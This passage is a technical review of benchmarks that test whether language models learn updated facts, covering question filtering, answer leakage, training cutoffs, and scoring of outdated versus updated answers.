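Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the question-answering benchmark *HoH* by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia, much like EvolvingQA. To measure how often an edited sentence contains a changed fact, they first removed edits that only corrected spelling, replaced a pronoun, or added or deleted text without changing the rest. Three annotators then labelled about 2,000 of the remaining sentence pairs and found a factual change in only about 400.

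Ouyang and colleagues report that EvolvingQA's method detects factual changes with an accuracy of 20.85%. But they tested only the text comparison, which treats every edited sentence as a change, so its accuracy is the share of edits that are real changes. In EvolvingQA, Kim and colleagues then use GPT-3.5 to decide whether there is a factual update, and the 20.85% does not include that step.

The figure shows how much depends on GPT-3.5. Suppose that 20 of every 100 edits are real changes, and that GPT-3.5 accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts a tenth of the other 80. It would write 28 questions, and 8 of them, or 29%, would be about changes that never happened. When most edits are not real changes, a 10% error rate on those edits is too high.

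Ouyang and colleagues trained a small language model on their labelled pairs to recognise factual changes. It was right on 96.8% of the pairs they held back for testing. Over five months, the text comparison found about 3.7 million changed sentence pairs. The simple rules reduced these to 943,142, and the small model reduced them further to 133,973. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and reviewed the questions, and 101,253 passed.

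Some odd items still passed. One asks which opponent Jamaica's football team had played when the article's list of appearances and goals was last correct. The answer changes from Canada to Dominica to Venezuela, but only because editors updated a maintenance note. Another asks about the median income in Otago, New Zealand, and the answers are $30,000 and $39,100, each with the national figure for comparison. These look like results from two censuses, in which case the old answer is still true for its year.

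A tester can prevent some of these errors by choosing the facts more carefully. *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which also compared Wikidata copies, used only relations on an approved list and ran a final database query to check that each question still had a single valid answer. *Look It Up* (2025) used human annotators to choose questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoff. The annotators kept questions about things that tend to change, such as who holds an office, and removed any for which they could not reliably establish a change. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

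Careful selection still cannot correct errors in the source. The 2021 benchmark gives "Logan International Airport is named after Boston" as an example of a time-invariant fact. The airport is in Boston, but it is named after Edward Lawrence Logan, a general and politician. A model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong both before and after an update, and a model that learned the correct answer from new text would appear to have forgotten a fact.

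### Questions that give the answer away

Testers could remove questions that contain their own answer, but an exact search for the answer would miss the one about Niimi station. It asks for the railway station in Niimi where three lines meet, so it contains "station" and "Niimi" but not the phrase "Niimi station". To catch it, a tester would have to check whether all the words of the answer appear in the question, in any order. TemporalWiki's rule about one name containing another would remove the equivalent fact, that Niimi station is located in Niimi.

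Language models often include the answer in the questions they write. In *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote questions meant to extract specific details from documents. Before filtering, 45% to 65% of the documents in four collections had at least one question that contained a correct answer word for word. The share of questions with this problem must be lower, since each document went through several rounds of rewriting.

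Questions can leak their answers even when no language model wrote them. Phan and Nguyen made ViAdminShift's questions from fixed templates and official tables, but a model could still copy the answer from the question in 779 of them, almost a tenth of the benchmark. These questions ask for the new name of a renamed commune or ward, and that name appears somewhere in the old address. Phan and Nguyen found them by comparing names without accent marks, which catches more matches, and left them out of their main comparison of changed and unchanged places.

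The question about Macron and the television licence fee has a different weakness. It doesn't name him, but it mentions being re-elected as president in 2022, and only one person could be re-elected. Comparing words cannot catch this, but a tester can give the question to a model that has not seen the relevant text. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), researchers asked a model each question without the supporting passage and counted a correct answer as a leak. When a model had written the questions and passages from scratch, 19% to 39% of the questions leaked.

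In EvolvingQA, Kim and colleagues trained one model only on text up to February 2023, and it can serve as a baseline. It already answered 4% to 5% of the new questions exactly right, about the same share as for unchanged questions. Those correct answers are not evidence that later training taught the model anything.

It is safer to keep the questions that an older model gets right, and report its score on them, than to remove them all. Some changes are predictable, such as a deputy taking over from a retiring chief executive, and a test without such changes would overstate how surprising real changes are.

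### Difficulty

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control how hard their questions are. GPT-3.5 selects the part of a passage that each question covers, and its questions often reuse the passage's words. For example, "How many states have accepted the Affordable Care Act Medicaid extension?" repeats its source sentence almost exactly, which makes the passage very easy for a search system to find. They suggest using a stronger model or better prompts.

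Difficulty can also differ between the classes of facts. Tang and colleagues record how often people view the Wikipedia page behind each question, which averages about 16,300 views for stable facts and 42,800 for evolved ones, presumably because editors pay more attention to famous people. Models tend to know more about famous people, so the evolved questions should otherwise be easier. If a model still does worse on them, as they found, the comparison probably understates how much the changes hurt it. They also record how many facts a model has to combine to answer each question. For example, one question asks which state preceded the country where Ksenija Zadorina is a citizen, and the answer is the Soviet Union.

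Rewording the questions alone can change the measured difference between old and recent facts. *Test of Time* (2025) tested three OpenAI models on events before and after their cutoffs, using multiple-choice questions made from Wikipedia's dated lists of current events. After another model reworded the questions but not the answers, GPT-4o-mini's drop after its cutoff shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 percentage points, and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.0 points to a gain of 2.8. The events were the same, so a small difference between old and recent facts may come from the style of the questions.

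### When one model writes and checks

GPT-3.5 both writes and checks EvolvingQA's questions, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation. If the model misreads a sentence when it writes a question, it may well misread it again when it checks the answer. They suggest using a different model for checking. *BioMol-MQA* (2025), a benchmark about molecules, does this, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate questions that another model wrote. On 100 questions, Claude's ratings broadly agreed with a human annotator's, except on how much technical skill a question demanded.

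Using a stronger model to write the questions also helps. For *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark about data that change over time, ten researchers rated 100 questions that had passed automatic checks, without knowing which models had produced them. They accepted questions and answers from GPT-5.4 most often. EvolvingQA used GPT-3.5 from June 2023, a much weaker model, so rerunning its procedure with a current model would probably produce better questions from the same Wikipedia copies.

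HoH suggests that a model can check its own work reasonably well, at least on the points it is told to check. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and reviewed the questions. Annotators then examined 500 of them and agreed that the two answers differed in every case, that the answers were accurate in 99.2% of cases, and that the question was clear and complete in 98.4%. But the question about Jamaica would pass all of these checks, because none of them covers whether the fact is worth knowing or whether the world changed.

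### What a check by hand can find

Tang and colleagues had four senior researchers in computational linguistics rate 180 question-answer pairs from EvoWiki, 20 for each combination of class (stable, evolved or uncharted) and number of facts to combine (one, two or three). The raters scored each pair from 1 to 3 on fluency, accuracy and whether the question had a clear answer.

For evolved facts that need only one step, the reported accuracy is 93.33%. This appears to be the points awarded divided by the maximum possible, rather than the share of answers that were correct. Four raters scoring 20 questions at up to 3 points each could award 240 points, and 224 points gives 93.33%. Because the lowest rating is 1, an answer that all four raters rejected would still score 33%. The missing 16 points could come from eight ratings of 1, sixteen ratings of 2, or a mixture, so the raters gave less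 than full marks in 10% to 20% of their 80 ratings.

They also judged accuracy only against the latest answer, so nobody rated the outdated answers, which Tang and colleagues use in their results. If an outdated answer is wrong, a model that repeats the real old fact looks as if it had never learned it.

Twenty questions per group are also too few to estimate an error rate. Even if all 20 had been perfect, the true share of bad questions could be as high as 14% (a 95% upper bound). *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests knowledge of UK public health guidance, reviewed 800 questions, about a tenth of its benchmark, and estimated that 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

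Most manual checks compare the answer with the source text. In *OKBench* (2025), which turns daily news into questions, annotators judged 92% of 200 questions clear and all the sampled answers correct, meaning that the answers matched the article. For *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), three students used context supplied by the researchers to label each of 240 questions by how quickly its answer goes out of date, and they largely agreed with a model's labels. Such checks catch a model that misreads its source, but they miss errors in the source and Wikipedia edits made months late.

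A stricter method is to have experts answer the questions without seeing the source. For *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), specialists did this for 11,468 model-written questions, and a senior expert reviewed every disagreement. They found problems in 1,726 questions (15%), including 384 with a wrong answer and 261 that lacked necessary context, like the Alaska question. The work took 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes per question. At that rate, one person could check all 23,283 edited questions in EvolvingQA in around 1,400 hours, which is less than a year's work, but the 198,109 new questions would take several years.

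Checking only the facts most likely to contain errors takes less work. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), researchers reviewed by hand only the facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question. They reviewed 237 facts, about a tenth of the benchmark, and removed 43. They then checked 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed and found only three errors.

This method would need to change to work for edited facts. Models with old training data are expected to miss the updated answer, so their failures would flag many good questions. A better signal of a bad question would be several strong models agreeing on an answer that is neither the outdated nor the updated one. For the airport in Boston, that answer would presumably be Edward Lawrence Logan.

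## How can one test serve models trained up to different dates?

Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in July 2023. His team is an edited fact for Llama 2, whose training data end in September 2022. It is an unchanged fact for Llama 3.1, whose data run to December 2023, because he moved before that cutoff. Likewise, ChatGPT's launch date in November 2022 is a new fact for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1.

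Suppose a tester labelled the Messi question "edited" in August 2023 and kept that label for later models. Llama 2 would probably answer "Paris Saint-Germain" and Llama 3.1 "Inter Miami". Llama 3.1 would seem better at replacing old facts, although the main difference is that its training data are newer.

Elbadry and colleagues avoid this by making the label depend on the model. Let $a^*(\phi,t)$ be the recorded answer to a fact $\phi$ at time $t$, let $\tau$ be the model's cutoff, and let $t_{\text{now}}$ be the date of the reference records. The fact has drifted for that model if

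$$a^*(\phi,\tau) \neq a^*(\phi,t_{\text{now}}).$$

Developers release models with later training cutoffs and testers download newer records, so a fixed label is only right for one pair of cutoff and download dates.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

In EvoWiki, Tang and colleagues treat the middle of their three dates, January 2024, as the cutoff. For a newer model, a tester can rerun the program with three later dates, which would change the class of some facts. For example, a fact that first appeared in March 2024 is uncharted in the published version but would not be if the middle date were June 2024.

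Each version still has only one middle date, and models in the same comparison seldom share a cutoff. Tang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, for which January 2024 works well, and a Mistral model with no official cutoff. Some facts they count as new may already have been in the Mistral model's training data.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, begin with a given model's cutoff and keep only facts that changed after it. Their program does this in five steps:

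1. Group the facts in Wikidata by subject and relation, such as Messi and "member of sports team", and sort each group by start date.
2. Keep a group if a new answer starts after the cutoff.
3. Discard it if the new answer is the same as the old one.
4. Find a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change, and keep the fact only if the article's summary mentions both the subject and the new answer.
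5. Fill in a question template for that relation.

Step 3 deals with facts that change and then change back, such as a player returning to a former club. Donald Trump was US president in 2020 and is again now, so a model with data only up to 2020 would look up to date on that question.

But the rule seems to compare the new answer only with the answer at the cutoff. For a model with data up to 2023, the answer changed from Joe Biden to Trump, so the fact stays in the test. If this model answers "Trump", it may be relying on data from his first term, and it would get credit for an update that was not in its training data. Checking the new answer against all the earlier ones would remove such cases.

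Wu and colleagues tested 12 models and grouped the questions into two- or three-month intervals by when the fact had changed. Although the prompt included the Wikipedia article containing the answer, most models did worse on facts that changed after their cutoff. In a multiple-choice version that offered the old answer as one option, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

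Wu and colleagues conclude that scores on earlier facts are inflated because the model can answer from memory without using the article. I think the rise in outdated choices suggests another cause, which is that the model's memory contradicts the article after the cutoff. If so, the later questions don't measure pure reading ability either.

The drop is also fairly small. The 819 questions for the newer models cover five intervals, so 5.5 points is about nine questions per interval. The similar trend in many models is better evidence, but they answered the same questions, so a harder batch would lower all their scores.

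### Answers that the model could have learned

Nakshatri and colleagues use the cutoff differently in evolveQA. They test whether a model gives the newest answer available before its cutoff, so they remove every later document before working out the reference answer. They then discard questions with only one answer left.

Successive announcements gave the number of AWS regions that support Amazon Kendra as 4, 5 and 7. If a model's cutoff falls between the second and third announcements, the reference answer is 5 and the outdated answer is 4. For a model with a later cutoff, the reference answer is 7, and both 4 and 5 are outdated. If the cutoff falls before the second announcement, the question is not in that model's test.

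The test has six versions for the 12 models. The version for a cutoff of August 2023 has 717 questions and the one for August 2024 has 922, because more facts had changed by then.

An outdated answer therefore means different things in the two benchmarks. In evolveQA, the newer answer was public before the cutoff, so an outdated answer means the model didn't learn the newer one or didn't recall it. In AntiLeakBench, a model without the article could at best guess the new answer, so an outdated answer shows only that the model's knowledge stops at the cutoff.

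Tailoring the test to each model also makes models harder to compare. Claude 3 Haiku, with the earliest cutoff, answered 205 fewer questions than Llama 4 Scout, and the two may have had different reference answers on some shared questions. Nakshatri and colleagues partly correct for this by matching the control questions to each cutoff too.

They also checked whether a model's stated cutoff matches its training data, using a membership-inference test, which estimates whether a document was in that data. Their version looks at the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and counts the document as training data if even those were fairly predictable.

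They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 documents from before the cutoff and 500 from after it in each subject area:

| Source | Before cutoff: counted as seen | After cutoff: counted as seen |
|---|---|---|
| AWS announcements | 76.9% | 50.4% |
| Azure announcements | 81.0% | 70.6% |
| WHO outbreak reports | 81.8% | 63.3% |

The gap does not establish that models know nothing beyond their cutoffs, although Nakshatri and colleagues take it as evidence of this. The method also flagged at least half of the documents that the model could not have seen, probably because announcements and outbreak reports reuse a lot of wording. The results suggest that older documents were more familiar on average, but a cutoff that was wrong by several months would probably produce a similar gap. The results also cover only one of the 12 models.

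### Rebuilding the test

A tester can also write questions about events so recent that no model has seen the answers. *OKBench* uses a program to collect news articles from the past 24 hours. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article and then checks that they are clear. The run on 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21.

Every run produces a different test, so each test gets a signature containing the model version, its settings, the time and a random code. Two testers can compare results fairly only if they used the same questions, so the developers ask users to cite the signature and share the questions.

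Without the article, GPT-4o got 60% of the March questions right and Llama 3.3 70B got 57%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. With the article, both scored about 96%. A model can do well on news from after its cutoff partly because it knows the background to a continuing story, but many of the questions weren't about news at all, such as one asking when the boxer George Foreman was born. Annotators checked 200 questions from another run and found that 66% were both clear and answerable only from that day's news.

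A model's OKBench score without the article is a poor measure of how much it knows about recent events. The benchmark also stores no outdated answers, so it can't show whether a model is repeating something that used to be true.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, so they didn't need a stated cutoff. They started with a collection of web pages from May 2013 and continued training on one monthly collection after another until July 2024, 114 in all. They then tested the model from each stage on data from many different months, which gives a grid of scores by training month and test month.

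One of their tests, TiC-Wiki, extends TemporalWiki from four months to the decade from 2014 to 2024, with sets of changed and unchanged facts for each period. Messi's move would belong to the changed set for mid-2023 and to the unchanged sets after that. Each label describes a period, so it stays correct for any model.

The score is perplexity on proper nouns, where lower is better. A model that gave every name a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. The score measures how well a model predicts the current name, but not whether it gives the old name a higher probability.

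On general web pages, models that trained only on each new month became much worse at predicting pages from earlier years. Mixing in a fixed share of older pages and shrinking the learning rate over the months nearly matched the performance of a series of models trained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. The older pages helped on mathematics but hurt performance on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch.

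This kind of grid needs a copy of the model from each stage of training. Developers of commercial models rarely publish these, so outside testers usually have to rely on the stated cutoff.

### Recalling an old answer or inventing one

Elbadry and colleagues also use the training cutoff to interpret wrong answers. They asked six models the same 3,511 questions. If a fact had changed after a model's cutoff, a wrong answer could name the person or organisation in place at the cutoff, name an earlier one, or match none in the dated records, which run to April 2026.

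For example, Llama 2 answered that Thomas Tuchel coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. He had left in December 2020, and the club had appointed two more coaches before the model's cutoff in September 2022, so the answer was already out of date at the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff used | Holder at the cutoff | Earlier holder | No match | Former holders, share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 165 | 190 | 864 | 29% |
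| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 46 | 58 | 395 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 81 | 76 | 332 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 19 | 18 | 226 | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 56 | 71 | 135 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 29 | 41 | 187 | 27% |

These errors fall from 1,219 for Llama 2 to about 260 for the models with the latest cutoff, largely because fewer facts had changed since that cutoff. Differences between the totals therefore mostly reflect differences in cutoff.

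Qwen and the larger Gemma model have the same cutoff in this analysis and almost the same total (263 and 262), but Gemma named a former holder 127 times and Qwen only 37 times. Gemma evidently learned older versions of many of these facts, while Qwen seems to have learned few of the facts. In every model, answers that matched nobody outnumbered answers that named a former holder, although the unmatched answers may not all be inventions.

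These researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. It scored 0.94 to 0.98, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But questions about later years are more likely to involve a fact that has changed, so the probe could score well from the year alone. When they used only questions about years after the cutoff, it scored 0.80 to 0.93.

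Knowing how often a post changes hands also helps. If a fact changed $\rho$ times a year before the cutoff, a simple estimate of the chance that it has changed by the year asked about, $t_q$, is

$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q-\tau)}.$$

For a job that changes hands every two years, $\rho = 0.5$, and $s$ is about 0.78 three years after the cutoff. This formula uses no information from inside the model and scored 0.709 on facts with at least one earlier change. The probe scored 0.905 on the same questions, so it captures more than the rate of change.

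One test of whether the probe's score depends on the model gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. The questions covered facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, so the facts had drifted only for the older model. The older model almost always got the higher drift score (with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998). This fits the idea that each model holds some trace of how current its knowledge is. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on its own cutoff, so part of the difference may come from the labels.

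### When the stated cutoff is wrong

Researchers do not always agree on a model's cutoff. For Llama 2, Elbadry and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use September 2022. Tang and colleagues list "between January 2023 and July 2023", which is apparently when Meta trained the model, not when its training data ends. For Mistral 7B, Wu and colleagues estimate 2022, Tang and colleagues found no official date, and Elbadry and colleagues use September 2023, the month of its release. The release month is almost certainly too late, since training takes time.

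If a model's training data end before its stated cutoff, a tester will expect the model to know things it never saw. Suppose a test has 200 facts that have not changed since the stated cutoff, but 60 of them changed between the real cutoff and the stated one. A model that knows 80% of the facts its data could cover might get 112 of the other 140 right and 3 of these 60. Its accuracy on "unchanged" facts would be 57.5%, and the tester might attribute the errors to forgetting. In evolveQA, the same mistake about the cutoff would make outdated answers look like failures to learn or recall. In Elbadry and colleagues' table, it would move some answers from "holder at the cutoff" to "earlier holder".

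The opposite error occurs when a model was trained on text from after its stated cutoff, for instance because its developer fine-tuned it on newer examples. Some facts that the tester labels new or edited were then in its training data, so updated accuracy comes out too high and outdated accuracy too low. The model appears to predict events that its training data described.

Both errors can affect the same model, because its data may be more recent for some sources than for others, so Cheng and colleagues estimate effective cutoffs source by source in *Dated Data*. For example, a model might have last year's news but a much older copy of Wikipedia. A single cutoff date based on the news would suit questions about elections but mislabel questions about villages that the model learned about from Wikipedia.

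Even for a single source, a model's knowledge doesn't stop sharply at one date. Wu and colleagues found that some models' scores start to fall before the cutoff, and suggest this is because people write most of the text about an event well after it happens. In Elbadry and colleagues' results, 454 of the 850 former post-holders that the models named had already left by the cutoff. Thin coverage of the final months could explain some of these errors, but cases like Tuchel's happened too long before the cutoff for that.

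The date in the prompt can also affect the results. Chat products often add today's date without showing it to the user, while the same model may get no date when tested through an API. Nakshatri and colleagues found that the date alone generally did not help models recall the current answer. It might still make a model more likely to decline or add a warning if the date is, say, two years after its training ended. Outdated accuracy would then fall even though the model had learned nothing new, so testers need to publish the whole prompt with the scores.

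A tester can leave out facts that changed within a few months of a model's stated cutoff date, but this leaves fewer questions. Keeping those facts and plotting accuracy by the month of the change, as Wu and colleagues do, is more informative because the plot also shows when the model's knowledge starts to become sparser.

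## Why should accuracy on outdated answers fall toward zero?

On unchanged and new facts, a higher score is always better. Edited questions have two scores. In the EvolvingQA results, Kim and colleagues mark accuracy on the updated answer with an up arrow and accuracy on the outdated answer with a down arrow. A model that has replaced Azerbaijan's old rank on the Human Development Index with the new one answers "91st" instead of "88th". If it has done this for every edited fact, it never gives an outdated answer, so its outdated accuracy is zero.

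A target of exactly zero is too strict for a real test set. The argument for zero holds only if the old answer is false at the later date, which is true of superseding changes but not of additive ones. The question must also be about the present, since an old answer can be correct for a question about the past. Some test items are also faulty. The old answer to the HoH question about median income in Otago is probably still true for its census year, so a well-informed model could give it. Kim and colleagues set a target of "close to zero", which allows for a few such cases.

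### Stale answers and other mistakes

Updated accuracy can't show whether a model still gives outdated answers, because it counts all wrong answers alike. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models on current Australian clinical policy. Ten models gave 571 wrong answers from memory, and the researchers were able to classify 153 of them by looking up the wrong values in official sources. Of these, 66% gave an Australian rule that a newer one had replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that no rule contains. Newer training text might correct a replaced rule, but it would do little for a model that confuses Australia with another country.

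The 66% figure probably overstates the share of wrong answers that are stale. Invented values are more likely to be among the 418 unclassified answers, because it is harder to confirm that a value appears in no rule than to recognise a replaced rule once someone finds the old document. If none of those 418 answers came from a replaced rule, only 18% of all wrong answers would be stale.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of error also differ inside the model. Elbadry and colleagues trained a second probe to separate answers that named a former post-holder from answers that matched nobody in the records. It scored 0.96 on average across six models, where guessing gives 0.5. Part of that score may come from how well known the subject is, since a model is presumably more likely to invent a coach for an obscure club than for a famous one.

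### Five outcomes for one question

Jang and colleagues have an item in their 2021 benchmark about who heads the euro zone's central bank. The old answer is Mario Draghi and the new one is Christine Lagarde. A reply can fall into one of five classes:

| Outcome | Example reply | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Updated only | Christine Lagarde | $u$ |
| Outdated only | Mario Draghi | $o$ |
| Both | Christine Lagarde, who succeeded Mario Draghi | $b$ |
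| Neither | Yves Le Maire | $w$ |
| Abstention | I don't know | $r$ |

With $N = u + o + b + w + r$ edited questions, the three measures are

$$\text{updated accuracy} = \frac{u}{N}, \qquad \text{outdated accuracy} = \frac{o}{N}, \qquad \text{outdated share} = \frac{o}{o+u}.$$

Both accuracies are calculated over all the questions, so they depend on how often the model gives either answer. The outdated share excludes all other replies, so it measures only how often the model gives the outdated answer relative to the updated one.

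Abstentions need their own class because they lower outdated accuracy without any update to the model's knowledge. A model that declines every question has zero outdated accuracy and zero updated accuracy, and its outdated share is undefined (0/0). A user would rather read "I don't know" than a former president's name, so a tester shouldn't count the two as the same failure. In one of their two scoring programs, Phan and Nguyen put wrong names, refusals and empty replies into a single "other" class. This is enough for counting outdated answers, but it doesn't show whether a model declined to answer or gave a wrong name.

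Replies that name both answers are harder to score because the usual rules disagree about them. Exact match gives "Christine Lagarde, who succeeded Mario Draghi" zero for both answers, while a rule that only checks whether the stored answer appears in the reply would count it as both updated and outdated. Phan and Nguyen decided in advance that their main score would count only replies that name the new unit alone. They later split the replies that name both by which name came first. In a sample of replies that named the old province first, they judged that about a third settled on the new one, some after a long explanation. "It was in Bình Dương, which has since merged into Ho Chi Minh City" is a good answer even though the old name comes first.

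*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle obsolete facts in their stored memory, includes a reply that shows the weakness of scoring answers by string matching. Asked about the novel *Our Mutual Friend*, a model answered "Charles Darwin (incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens)". The scoring program marked the reply as current because it contained the expected string, but it would have done so with either man's name as the expected string. The same program accepted the obsolete answer "rugby union" because it contains the current answer, "rugby".

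The "neither" class can also hide old answers. Most tests store only one outdated answer per question, usually the last one before the change. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama 2 about Paris Saint-Germain, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had already left by the model's cutoff. A test that stored only the coach at the cutoff would have counted this answer as made up. A wrong stored answer has the same effect. Jang and colleagues list Luis Enrique as the old answer for the manager of Chelsea football club, but he never managed Chelsea. One of their models answered "Jose Mourinho", who had managed the club twice. That answer is out of date, but it matches neither the stored outdated answer nor the updated one.

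### One hundred edited questions

Suppose a model answers 100 edited questions before an update. Its developer then tries two ways of training it on newer text, one that works well and one that damages the model. The numbers below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, "other" includes wrong answers, abstentions and replies that name both answers.

| | Before updating | Well updated | Damaged by training |
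|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated answers | 60 | 8 | 3 |
| Updated answers | 5 | 72 | 3 |
| Other answers | 35 | 20 | 94 |
| Outdated accuracy | 60% | 8% | 3% |
| Updated accuracy | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| Outdated share | 92% | 10% | 50% |

By outdated accuracy alone, the damaged model is the best of the three, but only because it gives few correct answers of any date. Training can cause this kind of damage. Jang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on recent news with a learning rate ten times higher than in their other GPT-2 experiment. (The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.) The model's score on time-invariant facts fell from 38.1% to 23.0%, and its score on questions about the news itself fell from 4.4% to 1.6%. A tester who had looked only at outdated answers might well have seen an improvement.

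The outdated share puts the models in a more sensible order, because losing the old answer doesn't improve the score of a model that hasn't learned the new one. But the damaged model's 50% comes from only six answers, three of them outdated. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%, so the model could nearly always prefer the new answer or nearly always prefer the old one. A model that gave 40 outdated and 40 updated answers would have the same 50%, but it would evidently have learned a great deal and replaced about half of it. A published share should therefore include both counts.

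This ratio predates the benchmarks for updated knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used the same formula in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* and called it the memorization ratio. They gave a model a passage in which they had replaced the correct answer with a substitute, for example changing Germany to Taiwan as the country the United States declared war on in 1917. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else, and divided the number of original answers by the sum of original and substitute answers. Like the outdated share, this ratio leaves out the third category, which was often large in their experiments. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that the ratio is uninformative about questions whose original answer the model may never have known.

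A score near zero on outdated answers is therefore necessary for a good update but not sufficient. It has to be reported with updated accuracy, which exposes the damaged model, and with accuracy on unchanged facts. Suppose a developer trains a model repeatedly on only the edited facts, and it then gives 2 outdated answers and 90 updated ones. This is the best result so far on the edited questions, but the model's accuracy on unchanged facts might have dropped from 80% to 30%.

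Accuracy on unchanged facts also helps to explain why old answers disappeared. If a model stops giving 90% of its old answers on edited questions but keeps 95% of its correct answers on unchanged ones, the training removed mainly outdated answers. If it loses 90% of both, the training removed current answers as readily as outdated ones, and the loss of the old answers is no evidence that the model learned that anything had changed.

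### Why partial credit cannot reach zero

Kim and colleagues report both exact match and token F1, but only exact match can reach zero for a well-updated model. Suppose the outdated answer to a question is "March 2021" and the updated answer is "March 2023". A model that correctly answers "March 2023" still gets a token F1 of 0.5 against the outdated answer because half the words match.

A perfectly updated model gives the updated answer $u_i$ to every question $i$. Its outdated F1 is then the average overlap between the two stored answers, $u_i$ and $o_i$:

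$$\text{floor} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_1(u_i, o_i).$$

This floor depends only on the test set. If 30 of 100 questions have answers like the two dates above and the other 70 pairs have no words in common, the floor is 15%. "88th" and "91st" share no words, so that pair adds nothing to the floor. Kim and colleagues apparently keep words like "the" when they compare answers, so "the Labour Party" and "the Conservative Party" share two of their three words and score 0.67.

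The same overlap raises a stale model's updated F1, because token F1 gives the same value whichever answer is the reference. A model that repeats every old answer gets 100% on outdated F1 and, in the example with 30 dates, 15% on updated F1. The gap between a fully stale model and a fully updated one therefore shrinks from 100 points to 85 on each score, and the floor depends on the share of dates in the test set.

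In EvolvingQA, the continually trained models score roughly 2% to 3% on outdated answers by exact match and 7% to 8% by token F1. Some of the difference must come from this kind of overlap, though partly correct names would also raise F1. A tester can calculate the floor before running any model and publish it next to the score.

Exact match has the opposite weakness, because a model can score zero while still giving the outdated answer. A chat model that replies "The president is Mario Draghi" scores zero because of the extra words. Kim and colleagues largely avoid this by first training their models on 80,000 questions about unchanged topics, which teaches them to reply with only a short answer. Testers can't do that with a commercial chatbot they can reach only through its developer's service.

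Nakshatri and colleagues use a language model as a judge instead. Claude Sonnet 4 is given the question, the current answer and the answers from earlier documents, and labels each reply current, outdated or incorrect. They checked the judge and found it about 96% accurate. Because the judge is given several earlier answers, a reply that is two changes behind can still count as outdated. A reply that names both the old and the new answer has no separate label, so its label depends on how the judge applies its instructions.

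### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

A tester can avoid the problem of matching free text by giving the model only two possibilities. Kim and colleagues do this in an additional experiment. The model doesn't write anything. Instead, they calculate how probable it finds each of the two stored answers and count the more probable one as its choice. For an answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and a question $q$, the calculation adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

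$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

A model with no preference between the two options picks the outdated answer about 50% of the time. A perfectly updated model should never pick it, and a model that knew all the old answers and none of the new ones would pick it close to 100% of the time.

A forced choice measures only which of the two answers the model gives a higher probability, even if both probabilities are very low. Suppose the model gives "88th" a probability of 0.0002 and "91st" a probability of 0.0001, while its most probable answer is "76th" at 0.05. Its free answer would be "76th", which belongs in the "neither" class, but the forced choice counts the response as outdated. The result of 50% is ambiguous for the same reason. A model scores about 50% if it has learned neither version of any fact, but also if it has updated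 exactly half of the facts and kept the old version of the rest.

In the EvolvingQA experiment, the models chose the outdated answer about 50% to 54% of the time, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the models remain outdated. But their starting model, which had not yet trained on any of the later text, chose it only 52% to 54% of the time. If that model had known the old facts, it would have chosen them almost always. Scores this close to chance suggest that it had mostly not learned them.

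Answer length can also bias the result. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities unless the tester corrects for length. If every token has a probability of 0.1, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.01 and a three-token answer 0.001. If the updated answers in a test set are longer on average, even a model with no relevant knowledge will look slightly stale.

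Researchers still use this kind of comparison to decide when an update is complete. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models on invented biographies and then changed single facts, such as a person's employer in 2020 from Google to PepsiCo. They counted the training steps until the new fact became more probable than the old one. This works well for comparing how quickly models learn, and stricter criteria led to the same conclusions, but it is a weak test of whether the old answer has gone. When the new fact has just become more probable, the model might give PepsiCo a probability of 0.31 and Google 0.30. If the model picks its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chat products often do, it will name the old employer almost as often as the new one.

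A model that guesses will choose the old answer less often when a question has more options. Phan and Nguyen's multiple-choice questions have four options, including the old answer if there is one, so a guessing model will choose it a quarter of the time. A score of 25% on outdated answers in such a test is therefore not evidence that the model ever learned the old fact.

### Following the same questions before and after

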